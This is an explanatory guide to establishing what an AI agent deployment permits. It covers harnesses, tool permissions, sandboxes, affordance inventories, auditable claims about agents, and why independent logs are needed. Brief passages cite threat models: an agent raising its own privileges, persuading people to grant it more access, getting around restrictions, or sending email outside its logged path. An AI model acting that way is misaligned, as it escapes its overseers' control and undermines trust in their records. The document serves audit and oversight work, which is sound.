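# How to establish what an AI deployment permits a model to do

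## What a deployment permits and why risk claims depend on it

An AI deployment is a particular installation of an AI model. It includes the model, the software that runs it, the accounts and data the model can reach, and the rules about when a person has to step in. The same model can be used in thousands of deployments at once. A bank may let it only answer questions in a chat window, while a software firm lets it read the firm's code, run programs and publish the results. Developers increasingly run large language models, which take in and produce text, as *agents*, which use tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

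What an agent can do to the world depends on both the model's skill and what its deployment gives it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that, for catastrophic risk in general, a system's effects depend on its abilities, the actions open to it, the people who use it and the safeguards around it. Arguments that a system is safe rely on these factors to different degrees. A developer may argue that its model is too poor at chemistry to help anyone make a weapon, while a hospital may argue that its scheduling agent cannot alter prescriptions because it has no access to the prescription system. The hospital's argument is only as good as its record of what the agent can access. Compiling that record takes care because the relevant facts are spread across several pieces of software that different people configure.

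### How a model comes to act

According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the model never runs anything on its own. It can describe sending an email, but it needs a tool to send one. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a schema that fixes the shape of its inputs, but the model never receives the code behind them. When the model needs a tool, it emits a structured request, known as a *tool call*, that names the tool and fills in the inputs. Other software carries out the request and puts the result into the conversation, where the model can use it.

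The *harness* is the software around the model that passes it inputs, carries out its tool calls and keeps its logs. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness that OpenAI built for Codex, its software-writing agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool definitions and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user, and a single turn may include hundreds of tool calls. The main product of the turn may be changed files on the user's machine, with the final message only reporting that the work is finished.

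Each call runs in some computing environment and under some identity. A search of a company file store, for example, runs under a *credential*, which may be a password, a key or a service account (an account belonging to a program rather than a person). The file store grants or refuses the request based on that credential. The actions and resources a credential covers are its *permission scope*. Code the model writes usually runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files the code can access and which network addresses it can contact. If the sandbox has a network connection, an *allowlist* may restrict it to a short list of destinations.

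These limits often cover less of a deployment than its description suggests. Codex's sandbox applies only to its built-in shell tool, which runs commands on the user's machine. Users can add other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting outside services to a model, and Bolin notes that these tools are responsible for their own guardrails. TheAI agent can therefore be described as running in a sandbox when only some of its tools do. Tools also run in different places. The deployer's application executes most of them, but Anthropic runs some, including web search and a code sandbox, on its own servers, where the model can make several searches before the deployer's application receives any response.

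Describing a limit to the model is also different from enforcing it. At the start of a conversation, the Codex harness sends the model a message that sets out the sandbox's file and network rules and when to ask for the user's permission. The message helps the model avoid futile requests, but the sandbox blocks them with or without the message. Similarly, according to Anthropic's documentation, the harness of its coding agent, Claude Code, checks the tool calls of a subagent (a helper to which the main agent hands part of a task) against the user's permission rules as the subagent runs. An instruction such as "do not open the payroll folder" is not enforced in this way unless someone builds a check for it.

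### Capability, affordance and permission

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account by Harding and Sharadin, in which a *capability* is something a system would reliably succeed at if it "tried". *Just aware enough* (2026) adds, from the same account, that the success must come under appropriate conditions and must not be a coincidence. A model may therefore fail a test of something it can do. Testers respond with *elicitation*, which means working to get a model to show its full ability, for example with better prompts or tools. *Capability evidence* is evidence about what a model can do when it has the means and the occasion, and it comes mostly from such tests.

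The word *affordance* comes from the psychologist J.J. Gibson, who used it for the ways things lend themselves to action, as an apple does to eating or a trail to walking. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research, 2024) applies the word to AI and defines a system's available affordances as the environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world that are available to it. In an inventory of a single deployment, the affordances are those the deployment supplies, such as a tool, a credential or a network connection.

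The definition lets Sharkey and colleagues split capability into three sets:

- *Absolute capabilities* are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A trained model in cold storage, loaded on no machine, still has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now with its current affordances. A system that is good at browsing the web has no contextual capability to browse if it lacks an internet connection.
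- *Reachable capabilities* add whatever the system could do with affordances that it could obtain from where it stands. The authors' example is a model, such as GPT-4, that cannot add two six-digit numbers unaided but can browse to an online calculator.

On this account, a new affordance expands a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but does not change its absolute capabilities. An operator can therefore make a system more dangerous just by connecting it to something, without retraining or replacing the model. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that any decision to expand a system's affordances should go through an audit. They use the term broadly, to include the number of people a system interacts with and the guardrails around it.

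In the calculator example, someone who tested the bare model would correctly report that it could not add the numbers, but anyone who relied on that report in a deployment with a browser would be wrong. Ability and circumstance are also not always easy to separate. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a model with no skill at cyberattacks may acquire some if its system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) contains the documentation for attack software. They therefore treat prompts and searchable document stores as parts of the AI system whose capabilities an auditor examines. A deployer who records only tools and accounts would miss such a change.

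A later report from the same organisation, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), separates the opportunity to act from the authority to act. It is addressed to policymakers who want to reduce the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Stix and colleagues argue that researchers have not agreed on which capabilities would cause such a loss, what those capabilities consist of, or at what level they become dangerous. The report focuses instead on three factors outside the model that someone can change today: deployment context, affordances and permissions.

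*Deployment context* combines the use of a system with the environment in which it runs. An AI system that transliterates archival documents for an army and one that helps select targets both run in a military environment, but only the targeting system has what the authors call a high-stakes context. *Permissions* are a system's authorizations to exercise its capabilities through its affordances. In the authors' example, an agent may have enough technical access to a social media site to read posts but no permission to publish any. An agent that has permission to publish but no access to the site can't use that permission until someone provides access.

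In a record that has to support a safety argument, *permission* needs the stricter meaning of an authorization, enforced by some component, to perform a given action on a given resource. If the agent's account on the social media site can publish posts and only a line in its prompt forbids posting, a careful record lists posting as permitted.

Stix and colleagues advise deployers to check whether the task requires each affordance and to cut permissions to the minimum the task needs. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege, and permission beyond that minimum is *over-privilege*. Stix and colleagues also want deployers to consider every action that an affordance could enable. Listing everything a tool makes possible is much harder than checking whether the tool is present, so their description of affordances as easy to assess is fair only for the second task. For a tool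 that runs arbitrary code, the list has no obvious end. In one of their examples, an agent with access to cloud account creation and credential management can allocate itself computing resources or raise its own privileges. A model's *reach* is everything it could bring about by chaining permitted steps, including results that are not apparent from any single permission.

They acknowledge limits to the approach. Restrictions make a system less useful, so commercial and strategic pressure will tend to loosen them, and a sufficiently capable future system might persuade people to grant it more access or find a way around the restrictions. Even so, the idea has entered regulation. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to look for sources of risk beyond a model's capabilities.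 These include propensities (what a model tends to do) and affordances, for which CSET gives the example of the degree of human oversight. Oversight belongs in an inventory as the deployment's *autonomy level*, or how far the agent may proceed without a person's decision.

### Inability and lack of opportunity

Philosophers distinguish between general and specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player, who has both the general and the specific ability to serve when she stands at the service line with racquet and ball, but only the general ability when she is miles from a court without them. On one view that it describes, a specific ability is a general ability plus some further condition, such as an opportunity. Claims about what an AI model cannot do can be divided in the same way. An *inability claim* is the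 claim that the model lacks the general ability, so it could not do the thing even if someone gave it the means. A *lack-of-opportunity claim* is the claim that the model lacks only the specific ability, because the means are missing in this deployment. Inability claims can be mistaken when a test leaves out a condition that the model needs to show its ability. Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, imagines a man who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while he listens to one particular song. He has the ability whether or not the song is playing, but an examiner who tested him in silence would conclude that he lacked it. A tester who never finds the right prompt for a model can make the same mistake.

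The two claims are easy to confuse in conversation because "it can't send money" may express either. If an administrator connects a payment tool, a lack-of-opportunity claim about payments may become false, but the change doesn't affect whether an inability claim is true. A lack-of-opportunity claim also applies to only one deployment of a model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) observes that a system used inside the company that developed it may have different safeguards, affordances and permissions from the publicly released version. Someone who had examined only the public version would know little about what the internal one could do.

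The evidence for a lack-of-opportunity claim is therefore an *affordance inventory*, a dated record of every affordance in one deployment, with the evidence for each entry. The date matters because deployments change while they run. Someone can add a tool or widen an account's access without updating the record, and this unrecorded change is called *drift*.

### An invoice assistant

Suppose that a company deploys an agent to help its finance staff with supplier invoices. The agent has five tools.

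| Tool | What it does | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| `read_mail` | Reads email | The access of the service account |
| `search_files` | Searches company files | The access of the service account |
| `run_python` | Runs programs that the model writes | Runs in a container, a common type of sandbox |
| `fetch_url` | Retrieves web pages | Three domains only |
| `send_mail` | Sends email | Needs a person's approval |

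The assistant uses one service account for all its work. It keeps a notes file that it can read in later sessions, and it may take 50 steps before a person has to check on it.

In routine use, the model calls `read_mail` and finds a new invoice, calls `search_files` to find the matching purchase order, and uses `run_python` to compare the totals. If they differ, the model drafts a query to the supplier and calls `send_mail`. The harness holds the message until a staff member approves it.

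The company's risk claim is that finance data cannot leave the company without a person's approval. This is a lack-of-opportunity claim. The model is capable of writing an email that contains a page of the ledger, so the claim depends entirely on what the deployment permits, including any way for the data to leave that exists only when the assistant uses several tools together.

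## Stating a claim about a deployment so that it can be checked

Before anyone can check a claim about a deployment, the person making it has to settle what would make it true or false. Two careful people could examine the same systems and disagree about whether the claim "The agent has no internet access" is true if the container where the agent runs code has no network connection but the model can call a web search tool on the AI provider's servers.

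The sentence also doesn't specify which agent it refers to. A company may run forty copies of an agent, and one team may have added a browser to a few of them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on how banks could document their agents, identifies a single deployment by its model and version, harness and settings, tools, credentials, hosting environment, accountable owner, and the time at which this configuration was in force. If agents can pass work to one another, the list also includes who may delegate what. An agent with read-only credentials in a test environment and the same product with production credentials are therefore two deployments.

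A claim also needs to state the period it covers. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, notes that nobody can refute a prediction that something will happen unless it has a deadline, because the event may still happen. Herley had used a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that does not refute the claim that someone will eventually guess it. Similarly, nobody can confirm by observation that an agent will never contact the internet, although the right records might confirm that it did not do so in March. The international vocabulary standard for this field, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines a claim as a true-false statement about limits on a clearly defined property, with a "duration of applicability under stated conditions".

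Even when a claim specifies the copies, the version and the dates, the checker needs to know which records would show whether it is true. For a claim about internet access, the firewall log, the container's network settings and the agent's own log are all relevant, and they may disagree.

### Four elements and three verdicts

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turns these requirements into a definition. A claim about an agent is *auditable* when it specifies four things:

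- the policy that the agent should meet, and the version of that policy
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that the auditor needs and can obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict

The operator and the auditor have to agree on all four before anyone reaches a verdict. An auditor can see that "Our agent is safe" fails the definition without reading any logs. Zhao adapts the idea from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits, which requires a practitioner to ask before accepting an engagement whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained.

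An auditor's trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. The writer may be the agent, a server that issues permissions, or a gateway that carries messages out of the company. Often there is only one writer. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one the harness alone wrote the record of a run.

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that an action in scope violated the policy. It is *supported* if every recorded action in scope met the policy and there is evidence that the records captured all such actions. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

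The last verdict comes from an earlier framework by some of the same researchers. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) showed that omitting one field from a log's format can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however many events the log contains. For example, no rule about email recipients can be checked using a log that doesn't record them.

### A claim about email in March

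Zhao applies the definition to a firm whose agent reads one folder of documents, summarises it and emails documents to people. The example illustrates the reasoning but provides no measurements, because Zhao invented the records for teaching and did not run an agent.

The firm says that "a person approves every external email". An auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address between 1 and 31 March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each such email must be covered by a *grant*, a permission that the firm's authorization server issues. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash (a fingerprint that changes if the file changes), and a signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email went out. The auditor will use three logs, each written by a different system: the agent's log, the authorization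 server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

The new claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch of documents for one recipient at once. A customer who heard the firm's statement would probably expect more, so a firm that can support only the narrow claim should stop making the broad one.

Zhao then considers five states of evidence, labelled A to E. In State A, the auditor has only the configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain, although the task involves a single outside lawyer. The configuration establishes what the agent may do but contains no record of emails sent, so the claim about March is undecidable.

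In State B, the three logs are consistent for one email. The authorization server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the gateway recorded delivery to the same recipient with a matching hash, so that email met the policy. To support the claim about the whole month, the auditor would have to match every other delivery to an approval in the same way.

State C concerns an email to a press address. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed the email in the chat interface, but it does not identify a grant. The gateway delivered the email, and the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant that covers it. The user may well have intended to send it, but P-7 requires a grant, and a click in the agent's own interface does not count as one. This one email therefore contradicts the March claim.

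In State D, the agent's log again shows no grant for an email, but this time the firm has lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so the remaining records don't establish a violation, and the verdict on this email is undecidable. The auditor reports the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

In State E, the agent's log is digitally signed and each entry includes a hash of the previous one. The signature and the hash chain both verify, but the gateway recorded four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, and the log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. We can't tell whether the agent sent that email until another record identifies the sender. The invoice assistant's company could have the same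 problem if staff or other programs also use the assistant's service account.

### Why the agent's own log cannot support the claim

Suppose an agent's log lists two emails, both with valid grants. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without a grant that the log omits. An auditor who has only the log would see the same entries either way. The claim that every email the agent sent had a valid grant is true in the first case and false in the second, so the correct verdict is "undecidable" rather than "supported" or "contradicted".

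A decision rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Zhao's *same-records lemma* applies when two possible histories leave the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. A sound rule must then return "undecidable" in both.

A log kept only by the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, can never support a claim about *all* of the agent's actions, because the same log could exist if the agent had committed one more violation that was left out. Making the log longer doesn't solve this, and neither does signing it, since omitting an action changes none of the signed entries. Approvals have the same problem. If only the agent's software records them, the records could be identical whether or not somebody approved an email.

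The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions from its log but never invents them, so the log can still be evidence against that party. If a policy bans all external email, for example, one external email in the agent's log contradicts a claim of compliance. The proof also assumes that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them and that the audited party cannot alter their records. A company whose IT department runs both the agent and the mail gateway may not meet that condition. Independent records are necessary but not sufficient, because the gateway's log can support the March claim only if the agent cannot send email without going through the gateway.

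### What the agent could do and what it did

State A was undecidable because the claim was about what the agent did, but the evidence was about what it was permitted to do. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the evidence about an agent by when it becomes available: the declared configuration before a run, the steps recorded so far during the run, and the complete record afterwards. A claim about what a deployment permits needs the configuration, which can show what the agent could do, while a claim about the agent's conduct needs run records, because only they show what it did.

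A delivered email proves that the deployment allowed the agent to send that email at that moment. A month of logs without an external email does not show that the agent lacked permission to send one, because it may have had no reason to. A refused request proves much less than a delivered email, because the same request might succeed through another tool or under another account.

Lack-of-opportunity claims, such as the invoice company's, are claims about permission, so a clean delivery log for March would not settle them.

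The configuration an auditor reads may not be the one that ran. Operators often respond by claiming that the deployed agent is the one they documented. To settle that claim, Zhao would have the auditor check identifiers in the run records against the versions in force. The identifiers must cover the model, its tool definitions, and each control, such as an approval gate. Checking a claim about permission therefore also requires enough run data to link the configuration to what ran.

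Existing documentation may not provide the other half of the comparison. Zhao notes that a 2026 draft template from NIST, the US standards agency, covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. A company could fill in every field of the template and still have no documented version of its approval gate.

### Finding one route and ruling out all of them

"The agent can reach the internet" is an existence claim, so one successful request proves it. Proving "The agent has no route to the internet" would require ruling out every route, including those nobody has thought of. Herley describes the same asymmetry in computer security, where an observed failure can show that a system is insecure but no observation can show that it is secure. Mathematical proofs of security rest on assumptions about what an attacker cannot do, and a successful attack may show that an assumption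 was wrong.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares security tools to a fishing net that some fish will always slip through, and recommends improving the net after each escape. An operator who discovers a new route past the restrictions should therefore revise the claim as well as the configuration. The claim was false while that route was open, and closing the route does not show that no others remain.

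An auditor needs a complete search to support a no-route claim. The same-records lemma shows why completeness is hard to check, since a list of an agent's permissions looks the same whether it is complete or the person who compiled it forgot an entry. The auditor therefore needs evidence of completeness that doesn't depend on that person's memory, such as an export from the company's identity system. The export can show every permission the service account holds, including any that an administrator granted two years ago for another purpose.

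The search becomes manageable if every route passes through one place. When the network forces all of a container's traffic through a single proxy, the auditor can examine the proxy's rules and then look for ways around it. "Nothing bypasses the proxy" is still a no-route claim, but it is much narrower than the original.

Hsu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to companies where staff build agents on a shared platform. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its platform, and a single counterexample would refute a claim about all those agents. Hsu and colleagues propose making the claim about the platform's controls, so that forbidden actions are "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy", and having testers try to refute it by attacking individual sessions. This avoids examining each agent's containment from scratch, but a breach of the platform's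 limits voids the assurance for every agent that depends on them.

### Fixing the scope with an operational design domain

Engineers of automated cars faced the problem of scope earlier. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or in snow, so "this car drives safely" is too broad to test. The engineers therefore specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions within which a safety claim holds. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), using a definition from a driving-automation standard, describes these as the conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function", including restrictions on environment, place and time of day. Under guidance from the University of York, the developer must then show that the vehicle operates safely within the conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for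 example by handing control back to the driver. A developer who cannot show this may have to narrow the conditions.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) notes that aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf argues that general AI models should likewise be assessed under stated conditions, because without them the models have too many possible uses for their risks to be tractably assessed.

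The conditions a claim depends on can include rules as well as physical circumstances. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that may be physically able to cross a crowded hospital corridor when hospital policy forbids it. If the robot crosses during the forbidden hours, every guarantee that depends on those conditions no longer holds, even if the robot is physically able to cross.

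For agents, Hsu and colleagues consider the operating domain too little on its own, because agents can take a far wider range of actions than cars. They write the scope of a claim about a deployment *D* as

*S(D)* = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

Here *T* is how autonomously the agent works, *O* is its operational design domain, *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and *C* is the set of controls that contain it. An auditor can refute the claim by showing that any part of it is false. The claim is wrong about actions if the agent's account allows something outside *A*⁺, and about controls if a documented control is missing from the running configuration. It is wrong about the domain if the agent carries on after leaving it, and about autonomy if the approval logs show people accepting requests by reflex. The claim expires at the end of a stated period or at the first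 material change to the deployment, whichever comes first.

Stating a domain does not keep an agent inside it. If the invoice assistant's domain is "supplier invoices" but the assistant reads whatever arrives in the mailbox, an email about something else takes it outside the domain, possibly without anyone noticing. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on vision-based aircraft landing, observes that people use the term domain both for the conditions engineers ideally expect and for those they can truly specify. A claim about a deployment needs conditions that engineers can specify, preferably ones that some component enforces or can at least detect.

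### The invoice assistant's claim in checkable form

The invoice company originally claimed that finance data cannot leave the company without a person's approval. As a claim about permission, this could read as follows.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Configuration 14 of the invoice assistant met policy F-2 throughout the period |
| Policy and version | F-2, version 1: the assistant has no permitted sequence of steps that delivers finance data outside the company unless an employee has first approved the recipient and the content |
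| Meaning of "finance data" | Anything from the finance mailbox or the company file store, including copies in the assistant's notes file |
| Deployment | Every running copy of configuration 14, which fixes the versions of the model, harness and tool definitions, the service account's permissions, and the network and approval settings |
| Period | 1 to 30 November 2026, or until the first change to any of these |
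| Conditions | Only finance staff can start a session |
| Records and writers | Tool list and approval settings (exported from the harness by its engineers); account permissions and session access (exported from the identity system by IT); container and proxy rules (exported from the hosting platform by the network team); version identifiers for each run (written by the harness and matched to the hosting platform's deployment log) |
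| Contradicted if | The records show one permitted route out that needs no such approval |
| Supported if | The records account for every route out, each route is closed or needs such approval, and the identifiers match configuration 14 throughout |
| Undecidable if | Neither condition holds; the auditor names the missing record |

The claim that no finance data left the company in November without approval is about conduct, so it would need different records: the mail gateway's deliveries, the proxy's traffic and the approvals. The harness holds each email for approval. If it is also the only component that records approvals, the company cannot support the claim until an independent component records them too.

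The company's current description of its tools is not detailed enough to settle the claim about permission. "Runs in a container" leaves open whether the container has a network connection, and "the access of the service account" does not list what the account can reach. The auditor would first ask for the container's network settings and an export of the account's permissions.

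## Collecting what developers and deployers already document

Before asking the invoice company to export its settings, the auditor can read existing documents, including product manuals, security pages, contracts and *system cards* (reports in which an AI developer describes a model or product and how it tested it). These are easy to collect, and the auditor can use them to write a first draft of the affordance inventory and shorten the list of questions for the company.

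No single document covers a whole deployment, because several parties build it and each knows mainly its own part. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed agent products and found that developers often control only part of the system. OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software in its ChatGPT Agent, and has some view of how people use it. HubSpot, which sells business software, runs the platform for its Breeze agents, but the models come from OpenAI and customers configure the agents. Those customers cannot inspect the model, and they may use the agents in ways HubSpot did not anticipate. All the developers had limited control over the external tools that their agents call.

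For the invoice assistant, the facts might be divided as follows.

| Holder | What it knows | What it usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model version; any tools it runs on its own servers | What the company has connected to the model |
| Harness maker | How tool calls run; which approval, memory and logging settings exist, and their defaults | Which settings the company chose |
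| Tool vendor | Every operation its mail or file service offers; the permissions an account can hold | That a model is using the account |
| Deploying company | The service account, the network rules and the approval settings | Changes that vendors make on their own servers |
| End user | How staff approve emails in practice; which files they upload | Most of what lies behind the interface |

One firm may fill several of these roles. For instance, a company that writes its own harness can also answer the questions meant for the harness maker, although it may never have written the answers down.

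### What thirty agent products disclose

Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidate products and kept 30. Each had to be publicly available, suited to general tasks and able to act with little supervision, and either the product or its developer had to be prominent. The 30 are 12 chat products with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms, on which businesses build their own agents. The AI Agent Index website lists this 2025 edition, which describes the products as of 31 December 2025, as the current one.

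The survey has 45 fields for each product, and several correspond to entries in an affordance inventory. "Observation space" covers the information an agent can take in, and "action space" covers the tools it can use to change things and whether it can do so without approval. Other fields record memory, autonomy level, approval requirements, monitoring, stop controls, guardrails and sandboxing.

Seven of the researchers filled in the fields from public documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers. Each handled the same fields across all the products, and another annotator reviewed every answer. They ran no experiments on the agents, and for open-source products they read the documentation rather than the code. They then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded, and 4 of 30 gave substantive comments.

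The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Of the 240 fields on safety and evaluation, 135 (56%) were empty, compared with about 8% of the rest. Enterprise platforms, the category closest to the invoice assistant, had the largest share of empty safety fields, at 66%. The number of empty fields varies widely from one fact to another.

| Fact in public documentation | Products, out of 30 |
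|---|---|
| Support for outside tools through MCP | 20 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed traces of the agent's actions | 10 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Built-in limits on tool permissions or actions | 8 |
| Results of internal safety evaluations | 5 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

Staufer and colleagues give no equivalent share for memory or for complete lists of tools. They assigned autonomy levels based on the user's role and found that browser agents operate at the top two levels. They also found that approval rules vary by product type. Three command-line agents prompt for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, while four browser agents do so only before high-risk steps such as payments.

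The nine documented sandboxes are a minimum, since a developer may isolate its agent without saying so publicly. The annotators wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that something was absent. An assessor should keep this distinction, because recording "None found" as "no sandbox" would claim something nobody has confirmed.

A positive entry can also mislead, because it shows that the developer described a control, but nobody in this survey tested whether the control worked. For platforms, the researchers recorded the most capable agent a customer could readily configure, so a particular customer's agent may have fewer tools and less autonomy than the entry suggests. The survey is almost a year old and its answers need checking against current manuals, so its list of fields is probably more useful to an assessor than the answers.

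### What good documentation leaves open

Staufer and colleagues found information in all eight safety fields for only one product, Claude Code. They print its full entry as a sample, which shows how much an assessor can learn about a well-documented product.

The entry lists the file system, shell commands and MCP tools as the agent's action space. By default the agent can only read, and it asks before it edits files, runs commands or reads outside the folder where the user started it. It can write only to that folder and its subfolders. A sandbox for shell commands isolates files and the network, but the user has to switch it on. The agent keeps its memory in a hierarchy of text files. In a planning mode it has about as much autonomy as a simple chatbot, while in an automatic mode it can take many steps without approval.

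Much of this describes what a user may choose. To record one programmer's installation, an assessor would need to know whether the sandbox is on, which mode the programmer uses, which MCP tools are connected and which passwords or keys the shell can read. Anthropic's manuals cannot provide these details, which are on the programmer's machine or in the employer's settings.

System cards are less common than manuals, and they may describe something other than the deployed product. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* counts 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy. Only four of them disclose safety evaluations of the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Staufer and colleagues say in their main findings that the same four have agent-specific system cards, but in a case study they say that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have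 a dedicated one.

The Claude Code entry suggests a reason for the discrepancy. Its evaluation fields refer to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models that can run inside the product. That card has a section on agentic misuse and results from a test of attacks on tool use. An assessor can use such a card to learn how the model behaved with the tools its testers supplied, but it is a poor source of information about the tools in someone else's deployment.

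ChatGPT Agent's documentation describes the product more directly. According to Staufer and colleagues, the agent works on an OpenAI-hosted virtual computer with a browser and a sandboxed terminal that has limited network access. It needs the user's approval for sensitive operations such as checkout. It also signs its web requests cryptographically so websites can confirm where they came from. An assessor could draft four or five inventory entries from this description, but no one could check a claim that relied on "limited" or "sensitive" without a list of what each word covers.

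These facts concern products offered to the public. Staufer and colleagues excluded systems that companies use only internally, so their survey doesn't cover the tools or permissions of a laboratory's own research agents. In their work on internal deployment, Stix and colleagues quote the *International AI Safety Report*'s statement that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". They recommend that a laboratory write a system card before it deploys an advanced system internally. The card would cover the system's capabilities, evaluations and safety measures, and the laboratory would share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. Even if laboratories adopt the proposal, an outside assessor may need permission to read the card.

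### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

Regulators have begun to ask for some of the missing information. The EU's code for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but providers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

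An appendix to the chapter, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces online, lists 13 "model affordances and other systemic risk sources". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* presents them in one sequence, but they fall into groups by subject:

- **How the model can act:** access to tools, computing power or physical systems; scalability, such as running many copies in parallel; the level of human oversight; and interactions with other AI systems.
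- **How the provider releases and protects it:** release and distribution strategies; vulnerability to the removal of guardrails; vulnerability to theft or leakage of the model; weak infrastructure security; and a lack of explainability or transparency.
- **Who uses it and what it may affect:** the number of business and end users; the balance between attackers and defenders; the vulnerability of the environment that the model may affect; and inappropriate use.

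The Code does not mark which of the 13 items are affordances and which are other sources of risk. An inventory of one deployment would mostly draw on the items about actions the model can take. Attackers' motivation to misuse a model, for example, matters to a risk assessment, but it is not something a deployment gives the model.

Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a *Model Report* before they put a model on the market. It must include a "high-level description" of the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities and affordances, including how these differ from those of the provider's other models. The provider must also describe how people have used the model and are likely to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, which gives the AI Office some information about internal use. The report must also include the system prompt and explain the provider's assumptions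 about how others will build the model into their systems.

The Code also requires a provider to update the report if a change in affordances, such as access to additional tools, materially undermines the provider's case that the risks are acceptable. If the provider deliberately makes such a change to a model it is about to release, it must update the report before the release.

An assessor outside the AI Office will usually see much less than the full report. Providers publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive details. On request, they must give the AI Office a more detailed account of how the model fits into AI systems, but only as far as they know it. A model developer that doesn't know about the invoice company can meet all these duties without recording anything about that company's service account.

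### Duties for high-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act's own documentation duties come closer to an affordance inventory, because they apply to whole systems. Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must draw up technical documentation before putting the system on the market or into service, and must keep it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents. They include:

- the system's intended purpose and version
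- how it interacts with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems
- how its software components build on or feed into one another
- an assessment of the human oversight it needs

An assessor could use each of these to build an inventory, although a provider could describe a connection to a mail server without listing every permission of the account that uses it. The file is for the authorities rather than the public, so an independent assessor would normally have to ask the provider for it.

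Article 11 is in the same section of the Act as the duties on logging and human oversight. Zhao gives the current start dates for those duties as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An assessor working in December 2026 therefore cannot count on finding an Article 11 file. An assistant that only matches supplier invoices to purchase orders would probably not be high-risk, in which case its provider would never have to produce one.

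### Why the NIST draft stops at the model

NIST's draft documentation standard would not fill this gap, since it covers only datasets and models. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) says the draft leaves out whole systems because practices for documenting them are less mature. It defines a model as only its architecture and parameters (the numbers set during training), which excludes even a filter that checks the model's output.

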